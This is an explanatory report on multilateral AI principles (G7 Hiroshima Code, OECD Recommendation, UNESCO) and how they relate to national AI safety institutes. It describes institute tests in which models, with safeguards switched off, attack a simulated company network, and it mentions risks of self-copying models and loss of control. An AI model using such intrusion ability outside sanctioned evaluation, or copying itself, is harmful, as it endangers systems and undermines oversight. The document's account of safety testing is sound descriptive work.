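# Multilateral AI safety principles and their influence on national safety institutions

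## What are these principles, and what is a national AI safety institution?

Multilateral AI safety principles are texts in which groups of governments agree on how people should develop and use artificial intelligence without causing undue harm. Most come from the Group of Seven (G7), the Group of Twenty (G20), the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and the United Nations. No court can enforce these texts. A national AI safety institution is a public body that tests the most capable AI systems, studies their risks and writes guidance about them. Britain opened one in November 2023, and about a dozen governments now have similar bodies under various names.

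Many of the governments that signed the texts also founded the institutions, and they did both in the same three years. This overlap alone does not show that the texts led to the institutions.

### Who sits where, and how a text comes about

The G7 consists of Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, and the presidents of the European Council and the European Commission attend for the European Union. It began in 1975 as a meeting of six countries about the economy after the first oil crisis. According to the French Foreign Ministry's *France's action in the G7* (2026), the group has no legal existence, permanent secretariat or official members. The country that holds the chair for the year hosts the summit, organises the ministers' meetings and provides the resources. The leaders or their ministers negotiate G7 texts and issue them as joint statements,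 which tend to reflect the chair's interests. Under Italy in 2024, the leaders backed a scheme for companies that apply the G7's code of conduct for AI developers. Under Canada in 2025, they issued a statement on AI and prosperity, much of it about getting smaller firms to use AI. France had the chair in 2026, and the United States takes it in 2027.

The G20 is larger and more divided than the G7. All the G7 countries belong, alongside China, India, Russia, Brazil, Saudi Arabia and seven others, plus the European Union and the African Union. The *G20@20 Review* (2025), published by South Africa's G20 Presidency, defines the group's informality as the absence of a charter, treaty or permanent secretariat. Members decide by consensus, so one determined member can block a text. Three quarters of members think the group has become less effective over time. The United States, this year's chair,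 left South Africa off its list for the leaders' meeting in Miami on 14 and 15 December and added Poland, as The Rio Times reported in *US Drops South Africa From G20 Invites* (2026). Because the G20 has no charter, South Africa has no written membership rule to appeal to.

The OECD, by contrast, is a formal organisation with a founding treaty from 1960, a permanent staff and 38 member countries, most of them rich democracies. China, India and Russia are not members. Its Council of member governments can adopt two main kinds of act: Decisions, which bind every member that did not abstain, and Recommendations, which are not binding and which countries outside the OECD can also sign up to.

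Each of the 193 member states in the United Nations General Assembly has one vote, and none has a veto. Most resolutions need only a simple majority, though the United Nations' *Functions and powers of the General Assembly* lists some subjects, such as peace and security, that need two thirds. Delegates usually try to avoid a vote by negotiating until nobody asks for one, and roughly 80% of resolutions are adopted this way, according to the United Nations' *How Decisions are Made at the UN*. They try to agree on the wording first because a state that declined to vote for a non-binding resolution is less likely to carry it out.

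### What "non-binding" commits a state to

The clearest definition is in the notes to the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), which describe a Recommendation as a "political commitment" that carries an expectation that the signatories "will do their best" to implement it. A government that does nothing faces no penalty, but an OECD committee must report to the Council on how countries are applying the AI Recommendation. The first report is due within five years of the latest revision, and later reports are due at least every ten years.

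The G20 and the UN General Assembly offer less. *What Does the G20 Do?*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, says that G20 agreements lack the force of international law and that carrying them out depends on each state's political will. Better World Campaign's *UN System, Explained* (2025) claims that the General Assembly has "political and moral clout" because every country in the world has a seat. This is a friendly estimate, since the campaign exists to win American support for the United Nations.

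Companies are under equally light obligations. Developers can choose to file reports with the OECD on how they apply the G7 code. According to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, staff check that the company has answered every question and that the links work, but they do not verify the answers, and being on the public list is not a certification. The French Foreign Ministry nevertheless describes the scheme as a mechanism "to certify" companies.

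### The texts of 2019 and 2021

Three sets of principles were in place before 2023, and the OECD's came first. More than 50 experts from governments, companies, trade unions, universities and civil society met four times between September 2018 and February 2019. Member governments turned the result into a draft, which ministers adopted on 22 May 2019. By the OECD's count, 42 countries signed up: its 36 members at the time, plus Argentina, Brazil, Colombia, Costa Rica, Peru and Romania.

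The Recommendation has two halves. Five principles apply to everyone who builds or runs AI:

- inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being
- human rights and democratic values, including fairness and privacy
- transparency and explainability
- robustness, security and safety
- accountability

Five further recommendations are for governments and cover research funding, digital infrastructure, policy, skills and international cooperation. Under the safety principle, an AI system should work properly and pose no unreasonable risk in normal use, foreseeable misuse or other adverse conditions. No provision specifies who should check this. Even in the current revised version, none of the ten items calls for a public body to test AI models. The closest is advice that governments consider controlled environments for trying out AI systems, but the stated purpose is to help systems move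 from research into use.

Eighteen days later, the G20's trade and digital economy ministers met in Tsukuba, Japan, and adopted the principles in an annex, stating that they were non-binding and came from the OECD text (G20, 2019). The G20 leaders welcomed them at Osaka the same month. China, India, Russia and Saudi Arabia, which had not signed the OECD text in May, accepted its principles in June, but only as guidance.

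UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, wrote for the whole world and on a much broader subject. Its *Recommendation on the ethics of artificial intelligence*, which member states adopted on 23 November 2021, contains four values and ten principles and covers topics including gender equality, ecosystems and cultural diversity. A few passages are stricter than anything in the OECD text, such as those stating that nobody should use AI for social scoring or mass surveillance and that people should not, as a rule, cede life and death decisions to it. The two-sentence paragraph on safety and security distinguishes unwanted harms from vulnerability to attack and asks everyone to prevent both. Member states apply the Recommendation "on a voluntary basis", by law or otherwise as each sees fit. Better World Campaign traces the General Assembly's later resolution on safe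 AI to this framework.

### Why general-purpose models called for something new

Much of the older wording assumes that somebody picks an AI system for a purpose. Under UNESCO's principle of proportionality, for example, users should be able to justify their choice of AI method by showing that it fits a legitimate aim. That works well enough for a program that scores loan applications, since an inspector can ask whether the scores are accurate and fair. A general-purpose model is harder to assess this way. Other firms build thousands of products on one company's large model. The same model can draft a letter, write software and look for weaknesses in a computer network, and its developer discovers some of its abilities only by testing it after training.

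Generative AI, which produces text, images or other content, reached the general public with ChatGPT at the end of November 2022. In their statement of 30 October 2023, the leaders of the G7 (2023) singled out "foundation models and generative AI". Foundation models are large models that others adapt to many uses. The leaders welcomed principles and a code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI. These organisations were a far narrower audience than the OECD's "all stakeholders", and they included the few firms whose choices mattered most.

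On 8 November 2023, the OECD Council changed the definition of an AI system in its AI principles to make clear that it covers systems that generate content. For a wider review, the OECD (2024) also surveyed the signatory governments on the main risks of advanced AI. Ministers then revised the principles on 3 May 2024, adding concerns that the 2019 drafters had probably not foreseen. They added misuse and use outside the intended purpose, and a provision that people should be able to override, repair or safely retire a system that risks undue harm or behaves in undesired ways. Mathias Cormann, the OECD's Secretary-General, said the new version would help policymakers keep pace with the technology.

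A government cannot learn what a particular model can do from better-worded principles. To find out whether a new model could break into a well-defended company network, officials need someone to test it, or they have to rely on the developer's claims.

### What a safety institution does all day

A national AI safety institution's main job is to run evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards hold. It also researches risks and testing methods, publishes guidance for others who test, and exchanges findings with its counterparts abroad.

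*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published by Britain's AI Security Institute on 1 December, is an example of the testing such an institution does. It concerns a cyber range, a simulated computer network on which a model can practise an attack without hurting anyone. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the American company Anthropic, became the first to complete an earlier range, which imitates a small and weakly defended company. The institute therefore built harder ranges, in consultation with the government's National Cyber Security Centre. Zero Energy, the hardest so far, has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in, so a model has to find a route that the builders did not design.

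The institute then tested three OpenAI models against it without human help. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra broke through in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

The testers ran the models with their cyber safeguards switched off, so the result measures what the models are able to do. A member of the public using the ordinary product should meet refusals that the testers did not. Results with and without safeguards both matter to a government, but those without are harder to get, because outsiders normally need the developer's cooperation to switch the safeguards off.

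Guidance takes longer to produce. The institutions of Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States belong to a network that works on it, and in 2026 they completed their first joint document on good practice. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes the document as guidance for independent testers on matters such as choosing a benchmark, keeping two evaluations comparable and getting the best performance out of a model. Individual members write on narrower problems. Canada's institute, for instance, argued for publishing as much as possible about a test while withholding details that would help someone build a weapon.

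None of this makes the institution a regulator. A regulator can give orders, as when a medicines agency keeps a drug off the market or a data protection authority fines a company. Britain's institute has no legal power to compel companies to share a model and relies on their goodwill, as *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out, and only new legislation would change that. The paper describes a case in September 2026 when, according to press reports, the White House asked the leading American developers to withhold new models from the British testers until US agencies had finished their own reviews. Access resumed after 17 days. The European Union's AI Office is an exception, since it both tests models and enforces the Union's AI law against their developers.

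### From May 2023 to December 2026

| Date | Texts | Institutions and summits |
|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | G7 begins the Hiroshima AI Process | |
| 30 October 2023 | G7 leaders welcome the Guiding Principles and Code of Conduct | |
| November 2023 | OECD updates its definition of an AI system | AI safety summit at Bletchley Park; Britain sets up its institute |
| February 2024 | | Japan opens its institute |
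| March 2024 | UN General Assembly adopts its resolution on safe AI | |
| May 2024 | OECD revises its principles | Seoul summit |
| September 2024 | UN members adopt the Global Digital Compact | |
| November 2024 | | Institutions found their international network |
| February 2025 | OECD opens the Reporting Framework for companies | Paris summit; Britain renames its body the AI Security Institute |
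| June 2025 | G7 leaders issue a statement on AI for prosperity | United States renames its body the Center for AI Standards and Innovation |
| December 2025 | | The network drops "safety" from its name |
| February 2026 | | New Delhi summit |
| 2 September 2026 | G20 ministers adopt the Carolina Principles for emerging technologies | |
| 14–15 December 2026 | G20 leaders due to meet in Miami | |

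The order of events doesn't show whether the texts produced the institutions. G7 leaders welcomed the Hiroshima texts on a Monday, the Bletchley summit opened that Wednesday, and Britain's institute dates from the same month. Two days was too little time for the finished texts to have much effect, but officials had been working on them since May, and the G7 leaders' statement also looked forward to the British summit. Later institutions could have been influenced by the texts, the summits and the British example, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that many were set up with British help.

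## What do the G7's Hiroshima principles ask for?

The Guiding Principles and the Code of Conduct that G7 leaders welcomed on 30 October 2023 cover the same eleven points. The Code is eight pages long and the principles five, because the Code gives more detail on what developers should do. Digital ministers had met online to discuss advanced AI on 7 September, according to that day's G7 (2023) statement. The drafters then worked so quickly that the G7's *Hiroshima Process International Guiding Principles for Organizations Developing Advanced AI System* still contain a promise to write a code of conduct, although the leaders welcomed the finished code at the same time.

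Both texts are for organisations that develop "the most advanced AI systems". Neither sets a threshold, such as an amount of computing power, that a company could use to tell whether it is included.

### Testing, monitoring and disclosure

Under principle 1, developers should find, assess and reduce risks throughout an AI system's life, including before they release it. They should use both their own testers and independent outsiders, and combine several methods, such as red-teaming, in which people try to make the system misbehave as an attacker would. Developers should also keep track of the data and decisions behind a system, so that testers can trace a fault to its cause. These measures should keep systems from posing "unreasonable risks", a phrase the G7 did not define.

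Principle 2 covers the period after release, because testing can't find every problem. Developers should watch for weaknesses, incidents and patterns of misuse, and deal with what they find. The G7 also encourages them to keep records of incidents and to consider helping users and outside researchers report problems. Its Code lists bounties, contests and prizes as possible incentives for reporting.

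Principles 3 and 4 cover how developers should share their results. Under principle 3, they should publish a transparency report for every significant new release, describing the system's capabilities, limitations and suitable uses. Under principle 4, they should also share information with one another and with governments, civil society and universities, including more sensitive material such as evaluation reports, dangerous capabilities (intended or not) and attempts to get around safeguards. A company whose model can design toxins well should therefore report the model's capabilities publicly under principle 3 and share what it knows "responsibly" under principle 4. The G7 gave no rule for deciding which findings only a government should see.

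### Policies, security, data and the rest

Three principles deal with how a developer runs itself. Under principle 5, it should write and publish policies for managing risk and protecting privacy, and set up internal arrangements to carry them out. Under principle 6, it should protect its models, servers and data against intruders and disloyal staff. Under principle 11, it should manage the quality of its training data to limit harmful bias, and obey the law.

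The Code is weaker than the principles on transparency about training data. The principles say that appropriate transparency about training datasets "should" be supported, while the Code lists transparency as one of several measures that "could" be appropriate. The Code is stronger on copyright, since only it has a line encouraging safeguards for copyright-protected content.

Under principle 7, developers should make AI-generated content recognisable where technically feasible, for example with a watermark, a signal in an image or text that software can detect. The accompanying data should identify the service or model but need not identify the user. Developers should also try to offer tools that let people check whether content came from the developer's system. Principles 8 and 10 cover research on reducing risks and the development of international technical standards, both of which help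 the whole field.

In Principle 9, the G7 asks developers to prioritize systems that address "the world's greatest challenges", such as climate, health and education. This principle differs from the others because it has little to do with keeping a system safe, and nobody could check it by testing a model.

The closest thing to a prohibition comes before the numbered list. Under it, organisations should not develop or deploy advanced AI in ways that undermine democratic values, facilitate terrorism or pose substantial risks to safety, security and human rights. The principles also rule out systems that "enable" criminal misuse, where the Code uses "promote" instead. A chatbot that a fraudster uses to write convincing emails arguably enables crime without promoting it. The difference is more likely to come from hurried drafting than from deliberate policy, but a company that wanted the narrower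 duty could cite the Code.

### How the Code turns a principle into actions

Testing is the fullest example. Under the G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*, developers should test in secure environments and at several checkpoints, particularly before release, and should keep their technical documentation up to date. The G7 also listed seven kinds of risk to look for:

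- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, including whether a system makes them easier for non-state groups to develop
- offensive cyber capabilities, such as finding and exploiting weaknesses in software
- danger to health and safety, including interference with critical infrastructure
- models that copy themselves or train other models
- harm to individuals and communities, such as discrimination and breaches of privacy law
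- threats to democratic values and human rights, including disinformation
- chain reactions that could affect a whole city, community or field of activity

A company about to release a model for writing software would learn from principle 1 alone that it should test the model and bring in outsiders. The Code adds that it should check whether the model can break into computer systems, run that check in a secure environment more than once during development, and bear in mind that defenders may want the same ability. The Code's version of principle 3 also lists what the company's transparency report should contain, including details of the safety evaluations, significant limits on performance, and the red-teaming results on whether the model was fit to leave the development stage.

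However, organisations commit only to "devote attention to" the seven risks "as appropriate". A company that considered the risk of models copying themselves, judged it remote and ran no test could reasonably claim to have met this commitment. The G7 also did not specify what test result should stop a release.

Security is the second example, and here the Code is more specific. Much of it concerns model weights, the numbers that a model acquires in training and that determine how it behaves. Anyone who copies the weights of a model can run it without the developer's permission, and can often remove its safeguards. In the principles, the G7 mentions weights once, among the things that security measures "may" cover. In the Code, it asks developers to:

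- assess their cybersecurity risks
- store and work with weights in a suitably secure environment that few people can enter
- manage known vulnerabilities and review their defences regularly
- run a programme to detect insider threats, with protection on a par with that for their most valuable trade secrets

This passage is meant to prevent "unsanctioned release" and unauthorised access. A company that deliberately publishes its weights has sanctioned the release, so the passage does not restrict it. The risk testing under principle 1 would address whether publication is wise.

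Both texts repeatedly use phrases such as "as appropriate" and "where technically feasible", and developers should follow all eleven points in proportion to the risks. This looseness is defensible, because the G7 wrote for universities and public bodies as well as the largest companies, and a fixed list of tests would have become outdated in three years of rapid change. But it also means that an outsider can hardly ever show that a developer has broken the Code.

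### The twelfth principle

Most organisations that use advanced AI did not develop it. G7 digital ministers addressed these organisations in the Comprehensive Policy Framework, which they completed on 1 December 2023. *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process* lists the framework's four elements: an OECD report on generative AI, the guiding principles for developers and for all AI actors, the Code of Conduct, and joint projects.

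The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Guiding Principles for All AI Actors* repeat the eleven headings and apply them, "when and as relevant and appropriate", to everyone involved in designing, developing, deploying, providing or using advanced AI. The ministers acknowledged that only developers can carry out some of them. For example, a hospital that buys a diagnostic system cannot secure the model's weights if it never receives them.

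The hospital can act on the twelfth principle, under which AI actors should look for ways to improve their own digital literacy, training and awareness, and where appropriate those of others. That includes learning how advanced AI may worsen existing risks, such as the spread of disinformation, or create new ones. The ministers also encourage AI actors to cooperate and share information about emerging risks and weaknesses. For the hospital, this could mean teaching doctors when to distrust the system's output and telling the supplier when the system fails.

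### What the G7 asks of governments

Governments get far less attention than developers. Each of the October texts uses the word "must" only once, to say that states must abide by their existing obligations under international human rights law.

The G7 also expects governments to write more permanent rules at their own pace. Developers should follow the eleven points "while governments develop more enduring and/or detailed governance and regulatory approaches", so the Code was at least partly a stopgap. The leaders did not agree on what those rules should look like. Different jurisdictions "may take their own unique approaches", wording that suited both the European Union, which was then negotiating a binding AI law, and members that preferred voluntary commitments.

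The G7 governments also promised to review both texts, update them as necessary, and propose ways of monitoring whether developers follow them. In the plan attached to their December statement, G7 ministers added that they would set up a website, continue joint projects with the OECD, the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (an intergovernmental initiative) and UNESCO, and press more organisations to commit to the Code. None of these commitments requires a government to test a model.

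### No call for a safety institution

Neither the principles, including the twelfth, nor the Code mentions a national AI safety institution or describes what one might do. But public bodies are included among the organisations that might develop advanced AI and so follow the Code themselves. Developers should also share information with governments and, the Code adds, with "relevant public authorities, as appropriate".

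Principles 1 and 4 can be read as implying a need for national safety institutions. Principle 1 asks developers to use independent external testing, which somebody has to carry out. Principle 4 has a similar implication, because an evaluation report on a model's ability to attack computer networks is of little use to a ministry if nobody there can understand it. A government that took both principles seriously could well have concluded that it needed its own technical staff.

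A government could have followed the principles without creating a new institution. A private auditor or a university laboratory can provide independent testing, and an existing cybersecurity agency can receive reports. The G7 wanted testing before release and wanted developers to address the risks it revealed, but it did not say that any of the external testers should be public bodies. The principles give a national safety institution useful things to do, but they don't ask for one, so any influence they had on the founding of these bodies must have been indirect.

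### Follow-up under Italy and Canada

Italy's presidency in 2024 focused on monitoring the Code. At the Apulia summit in June, the leaders reaffirmed a plan for the OECD to develop a monitoring mechanism, according to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Toolkit for small- and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs) deploying artificial intelligence (AI)*. The OECD then built the Reporting Framework, the voluntary questionnaire for companies. When digital ministers of the G7 (2024) met at Cernobbio on 15 October, their agenda covered AI in the public sector, digital government and digital identity as well as the Hiroshima process.

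Under Canada's presidency in 2025, the G7's emphasis moved further towards economics. In their June statement on AI for prosperity, the leaders named the Hiroshima Friends Group among the initiatives they would use to help developing countries build AI capacity, according to *G7 Leaders issue joint statement on AI for prosperity*, a summary by CADE, a civil society project on digital policy. The group thus also became a channel for development cooperation. In December, ministers of the G7 (2025) met in Montréal to advance their priorities in "economic competitiveness and prosperity".

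### The Friends Group

Japan has worked hardest to keep the process going. It promotes the Friends Group, a voluntary group of countries that support the spirit of the Hiroshima AI Process. The group began in May 2024 and has met in person twice, in Tokyo in February 2025 and March 2026. It had 66 members at the March meeting, according to *Outcome of the Second In-Person Meeting* (2026), published by Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications. By August 2026 the ministry's list had grown to 69 countries and the European Union.

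Companies and other organisations can join a parallel Partners' Community, which supports the group's activities. It grew from 38 members in March to 52 in October.

Sixty-nine countries are listed as supporting the spirit of the G7's process, which shows that its principles have spread beyond the G7. The list is weaker evidence of what governments do with the principles, because this support is a weaker commitment than the political one that comes with the OECD's Recommendation.

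In March 2026 Japan's ministry also publicised the Hiroshima AI Process Action Plan 2026, which the G7's digital ministers welcomed in May. According to *Results of the G7 Digital and Technology Ministerial Meeting* (2026), by Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, State Minister Noriko Horiuchi used the ministers' meeting that month to call for more developing countries in the Friends Group and more small and medium-sized firms in the Reporting Framework. These changes would add participants but would not make the principles stricter.

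### The ministers' declaration of May 2026

The declaration that digital ministers of the G7 (2026) adopted in Paris on 29 May has four themes: secure AI, AI adoption, the resilience of the digital sector and the protection of children online. Under the first, the ministers acknowledge the Hiroshima AI Process, commend the revised Reporting Framework and welcome the work of the Friends Group. Japan's ministry slightly overstated this in its summary, according to which the ministers recognised the whole process as an important platform for governments, companies and others. In the declaration, the ministers described the Reporting Framework that way.

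The stated aim of the 2023 texts was "safe, secure, and trustworthy AI". In 2026 the ministers wrote of "secure, responsible and trustworthy AI", and their passage on secure AI does not contain the word "safe". Britain and the United States had removed "safety" from the names of their institutions the year before. The ministers' concerns had changed less than their vocabulary. They still worried about design flaws, cyberattacks and help with chemical, biological and radiological weapons, and they wanted a "pro-innovation approach" to these risks.

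The declaration also comes closer to the work of safety institutions than the 2023 texts did. The ministers wanted governments to understand advanced AI, which is roughly what these institutions help them do. They also planned talks on making different methods of risk assessment easier to compare, and wanted members of the institutions' international network to take part. By then the institutions had existed for years, so the ministers were drawing on bodies their governments already had.

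### Evian and the chair's statement of October 2026

The G7 leaders met at Evian from 15 to 17 June and pledged closer coordination on the risks and opportunities of advanced AI. They directed finance officials, regulators and cybersecurity experts to assess how frontier models could affect financial stability, productivity and labour markets, according to techpartner.news' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026). They also discussed a "trusted partners" scheme that would give other countries access to advanced American models from companies such as Anthropic. The Hiroshima texts offered little guidance on access, because a code for developers does not settle which governments may use or examine a model that another government would rather not share.

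By September some members wanted a new organisation. On 22 September Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister, raised the idea of an international "technology stability board" with G7 counterparts. BNN Bloomberg's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* (2026) reported that the board would evaluate AI models before their release. Prime Minister Mark Carney had suggested a body like the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates the work of national financial regulators. An international body to test models would have gone well beyond the principles and the Code.

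The digital ministers met again online on 20 October, and France, as chair, issued a statement on the security of frontier models. A chair's statement is weaker than a declaration adopted by all the ministers, because it is the chair's account of the discussion. The Japanese journalist 春夏冬 (Akinai, 2026) described the statement in detail in *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明*, using the Japanese government's provisional translation, so fine points of wording may differ in the original.

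France divided the risks into two groups. The first came from cybersecurity problems and from unintended behaviour that could lead to a loss of control, and the second from malicious people who might use the models for cyberattacks or for chemical, biological or radiological weapons. "Loss of control" is a stronger term than any in the May declaration, though the Code had already listed self-copying models as a risk in 2023.

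In 2026, G7 ministers discussed what providers could do at every stage of development, including before and during deployment, to identify, evaluate and mitigate risks across the life cycle. This wording follows principle 1 almost phrase by phrase, but it is weaker. In 2023, G7 leaders had called on developers to take such measures.

The chair was firmer about information on risks and incidents, writing that G7 members needed a coordinated and converging approach and should use the work of their own national bodies, in voluntary cooperation with developers and independent experts. The statement also lists international sources of help, including the institutions' network, the main standards organisations, an OECD working party and the Hiroshima Reporting Framework. The plan gives national institutions a role they did not have in 2023, but again treats them as existing resources.

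The one new structure was an option. The G7 could set up a dedicated high-level group to coordinate its different strands of work, including when a serious and fast-moving development in frontier AI cuts across them. Four existing groups already deal with parts of the problem:

| Existing G7 group | Who sits on it, or where it belongs |
|---|---|
| Digital and technology working group | Not specified in the statement |
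| Cybersecurity working group | National cybersecurity agencies and centres |
| Cyber expert group | Cyber experts from financial authorities, including finance ministries and central banks |
| Ise-Shima cyber group | Foreign ministers' track under France |

If a new model suddenly proved able to break into banks, all four might have a claim to respond, and the high-level group would bring them together. The group would not test models, so it is a much smaller proposal than Solomon's board. Ministers did not decide to create it. Akinai thinks the preference for existing channels suits Japan, which can contribute the framework it already runs instead of competing to design and lead a new institution.

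Five other countries, including India and South Korea, joined the same meeting only for its session on children online. The session on frontier models was for the G7 and the OECD. Japan's interior minister, Hisayuki Fujii, spoke there of using the 69-country Friends Group to spread G7 values, but the Friends Group was not represented as a group in that session.

On 9 November France published the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (Élysée, 2026), in which policymakers, researchers and developers committed themselves to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. It is not a G7 text, but its signatories credited the Hiroshima process, the Evian meeting and the commitments companies made at the Seoul summit with laying some of the groundwork. They wanted common technical standards and evaluation tools that keep pace with the models. These goals are much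 closer to the daily work of a safety institution than the eleven principles of 2023 are.

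## What do the OECD's principles and company reports add?

The G7 has no staff of its own, so its members asked the OECD to monitor how developers apply the Code of Conduct. The OECD already had AI principles, which set out what governments and developers ought to do. For the monitoring, it built the Reporting Framework, a questionnaire that produces public information on what particular companies say they do. In theory, a body that tests AI models could use that information.

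### The revision of May 2024

Ministers kept the 2019 structure of five principles and five recommendations. The main safety change was a new provision on overriding, repairing or retiring a system that risks undue harm. In its notes to the Recommendation, the OECD says this is done "by human interaction", but the provision doesn't include those words, so an automatic shutdown would satisfy it as well as a manual one. Such mechanisms are required only "as appropriate", and ministers did not specify who decides when harm is undue.

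Two of the OECD's principles now address false and misleading content. The principle on human rights and democratic values says developers and operators should address misinformation and disinformation that AI amplifies, while respecting freedom of expression. Under the principle on robustness, security and safety, they should have ways to strengthen the integrity of information where technically feasible. The OECD's concept of safety therefore includes information integrity as well as malfunctions and attacks, so a safety institution that based its remit on this text could study faked videos as well as cyberattacks.

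The ministers also moved the provisions on traceability and risk management into the accountability principle and expanded them. Under the revised principle, organisations should manage risk systematically in every phase of a system's life, from planning and data collection to retirement, and cooperate with suppliers and users to do so. For example, if a bank's chatbot, built on another company's model, gives customers false advice about loans, the bank should be able to trace the data and decisions behind the chatbot. The bank and the model's developer should both deal with the risk, each according to its role and ability to act.

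For governments, the main addition in the OECD's principles is that countries should work together as more of them write AI policies, so that companies do not face conflicting demands in different markets. The other recommendations remain broad. For example, governments should consider paying for open datasets and should promote common technical standards.

An OECD committee concluded in 2024 that signatories were implementing the Recommendation and that it was a useful reference for national policy. The committee was partly assessing its own work, because it had proposed the Recommendation and oversees it.

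### The signatories and the Global Partnership

The revised text is still a non-binding Council Recommendation. At the time of the revision, the OECD counted 47 adherents including the European Union, up from 42 in 2019. According to the Council of the European Union's *EU's adherence to the OECD Draft Recommendation on Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the Commission had announced on 19 April, two weeks before the ministers met, that it intended to join.

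The OECD expanded participation in its AI work again two months later by merging that work with the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence, which had been a separate intergovernmental initiative. The OECD (2024) announced the merger at a summit chaired by India in New Delhi on 3 and 4 July. The combined body kept the Global Partnership's name and began with 44 countries on six continents. Under the OECD's *Future of GPAI and the GPAI Secretariat*, the OECD provides the secretariat and the rules of procedure, and all members are on an equal footing whether or not they belong to the OECD.

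The equal footing matters most to countries outside the OECD, such as India. India can help decide what the partnership works on but has no seat on the OECD Council, which adopts and revises the principles.

The merger also affects which companies may use the Reporting Framework. A company qualifies if it comes from an OECD country, a member of the Global Partnership or another country that has signed the Recommendation. Infosys, an Indian company, has filed reports. But *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), a study from the Brookings Institution and the Center for Democracy and Technology, found that these rules excluded organisations from 13 countries in the Hiroshima Friends Group. Kenya was one of them, although it belongs to the international network of safety institutions.

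### How the questionnaire came about

G7 digital ministers committed to monitoring the Code in their Trento Declaration of 15 March 2024. The OECD drafted a questionnaire and piloted it with 20 organisations from ten countries between 9 July and 6 September, according to the UK government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024). The organisations included model developers, start-ups, universities and firms that audit AI systems. The OECD presented the results to G7 members on 18 September and launched the final version on 7 February 2025, just before the Paris summit.

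Some of the companies that would answer the questions also helped write them. *Preliminary Insights and Recommendations for HAIP Reporting Framework* (Ema, Kudo and Jitsuzumi, 2025) lists 17 contributors, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Their involvement was useful because developers know what they can report and how much work it takes, but it also gave them a say in how demanding the questions would be. Even so, Bogen and colleagues found that fewer than half of the contributors filed a report in the first round. Meta and Mistral AI were among those that did not.

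### What a company does, and what the public gets

The first version had 39 questions, which the OECD grouped under seven headings:

- identifying and evaluating risks
- managing risks and securing information
- reporting on the capabilities and limits of advanced systems
- internal governance and handling of incidents
- marking AI-generated content
- research on safety and on risks to society
- work that benefits people more widely, such as health or education projects

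The company answers every question and attests that the answers are accurate to the best of its knowledge. The OECD then publishes the full report under the company's name and adds the company to a public list. The company should file again at least once a year. The OECD estimated that completing the pilot version of the revised form took about three to four hours. A small firm can manage that, but a large developer could not describe its testing in much detail in that time unless it had already written the material for another purpose.

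The OECD's staff check only for missing answers, broken links and whether the company comes from an eligible country, so being on the list is not a certification. The OECD also says companies must leave out confidential and other sensitive information, which excludes much of what developers should share with governments under the Code's fourth principle, such as details of dangerous capabilities.

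The only sanction is removal from the list, which companies join by choice. Under the pilot's rules, the OECD may remove a company that gave inaccurate information, acted in a way that did not match its report, or has not reported for more than a year. Since the staff do not verify answers, an outsider would probably have to discover an inaccuracy first.

### Why sources count 19, 20 or 25 reports

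All three numbers for the first round are correct for some date in 2025, as the publication dates on the OECD's list show:

| Reports published | By | Added since the previous count |
|---|---|---|
| 19 | 23 April 2025 | First group, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI |
| 20 | 28 May 2025 | TELUS Digital |
| 24 | 18 November 2025 | Milestone, Amazon, Hitachi and ABEJA |
| 25 | 29 December 2025 | Infosys |

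The confusion comes from the OECD's later overview of the scheme, *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, which gives the number of reports covered by the 2025 analysis as 25. The analysis's own abstract gives the number as 20, and the analysis appeared on 25 September 2025, before the OECD had published the last five reports. Bogen and colleagues worked with 24 because they stopped counting in late November.

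### What the OECD found in the first round

*How are AI developers managing risks?* (Perset and Fialho Esposito, 2025) compares the answers of the first 20 organisations under the seven headings. The analysis relies on what the organisations reported, so it cannot show how well their practices worked.

Organisations identified risks in very different ways. Larger technology companies tended to look at society-wide effects, such as large-scale misuse, while smaller ones concentrated on the sector they served. Many organisations combined measurements with expert judgement. According to the OECD's *G7 AI transparency reporting*, developers of highly capable models had set capability thresholds. When a model reaches one, for example by becoming able to help with a serious cyberattack, the developer adds safeguards.

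Many organisations reported red-teaming, and a growing number used AI tools to test other AI systems. They also described secure test environments and gradual releases, in which a company gives a new system to a few users before everyone else. Some relied on outside auditors or expert panels. *Shaping trustworthy AI*, the OECD's earlier review of the first 19 reports, found that every participant claimed to manage risk in several layers, so that claim does not help a reader tell a careful developer from a careless one.

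Companies that sell to the public often published model cards, short documents on what a model can do and where it fails. Companies that sell to other businesses mostly put this information in contracts, which outsiders cannot read. Some openly released models came with thorough documentation of their training data, but many business suppliers provided little. Most organisations told users when they were dealing with AI, but few outside the largest firms used watermarks or similar technical markers.

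These findings are plausible and fit what the companies publish elsewhere. They also match the Code's headings closely, but the OECD built its questions around the Code. A company that had red-teamed its models since 2021 would report that work under the Code's first principle, and so would a company that started red-teaming because of the Code. The reports therefore can't show how much the Code changed what companies do.

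### How far outsiders can rely on the answers

The twenty-five organisations that took part are a tiny share of those that develop or use advanced AI. They volunteered, so they probably have better practices than those that did not, or at least more staff to describe their practices. Some did not develop advanced AI. TELUS Digital marked several sections as not applicable because it did not deploy such systems, and the consultancy Data Privacy and AI described how it advised its clients.

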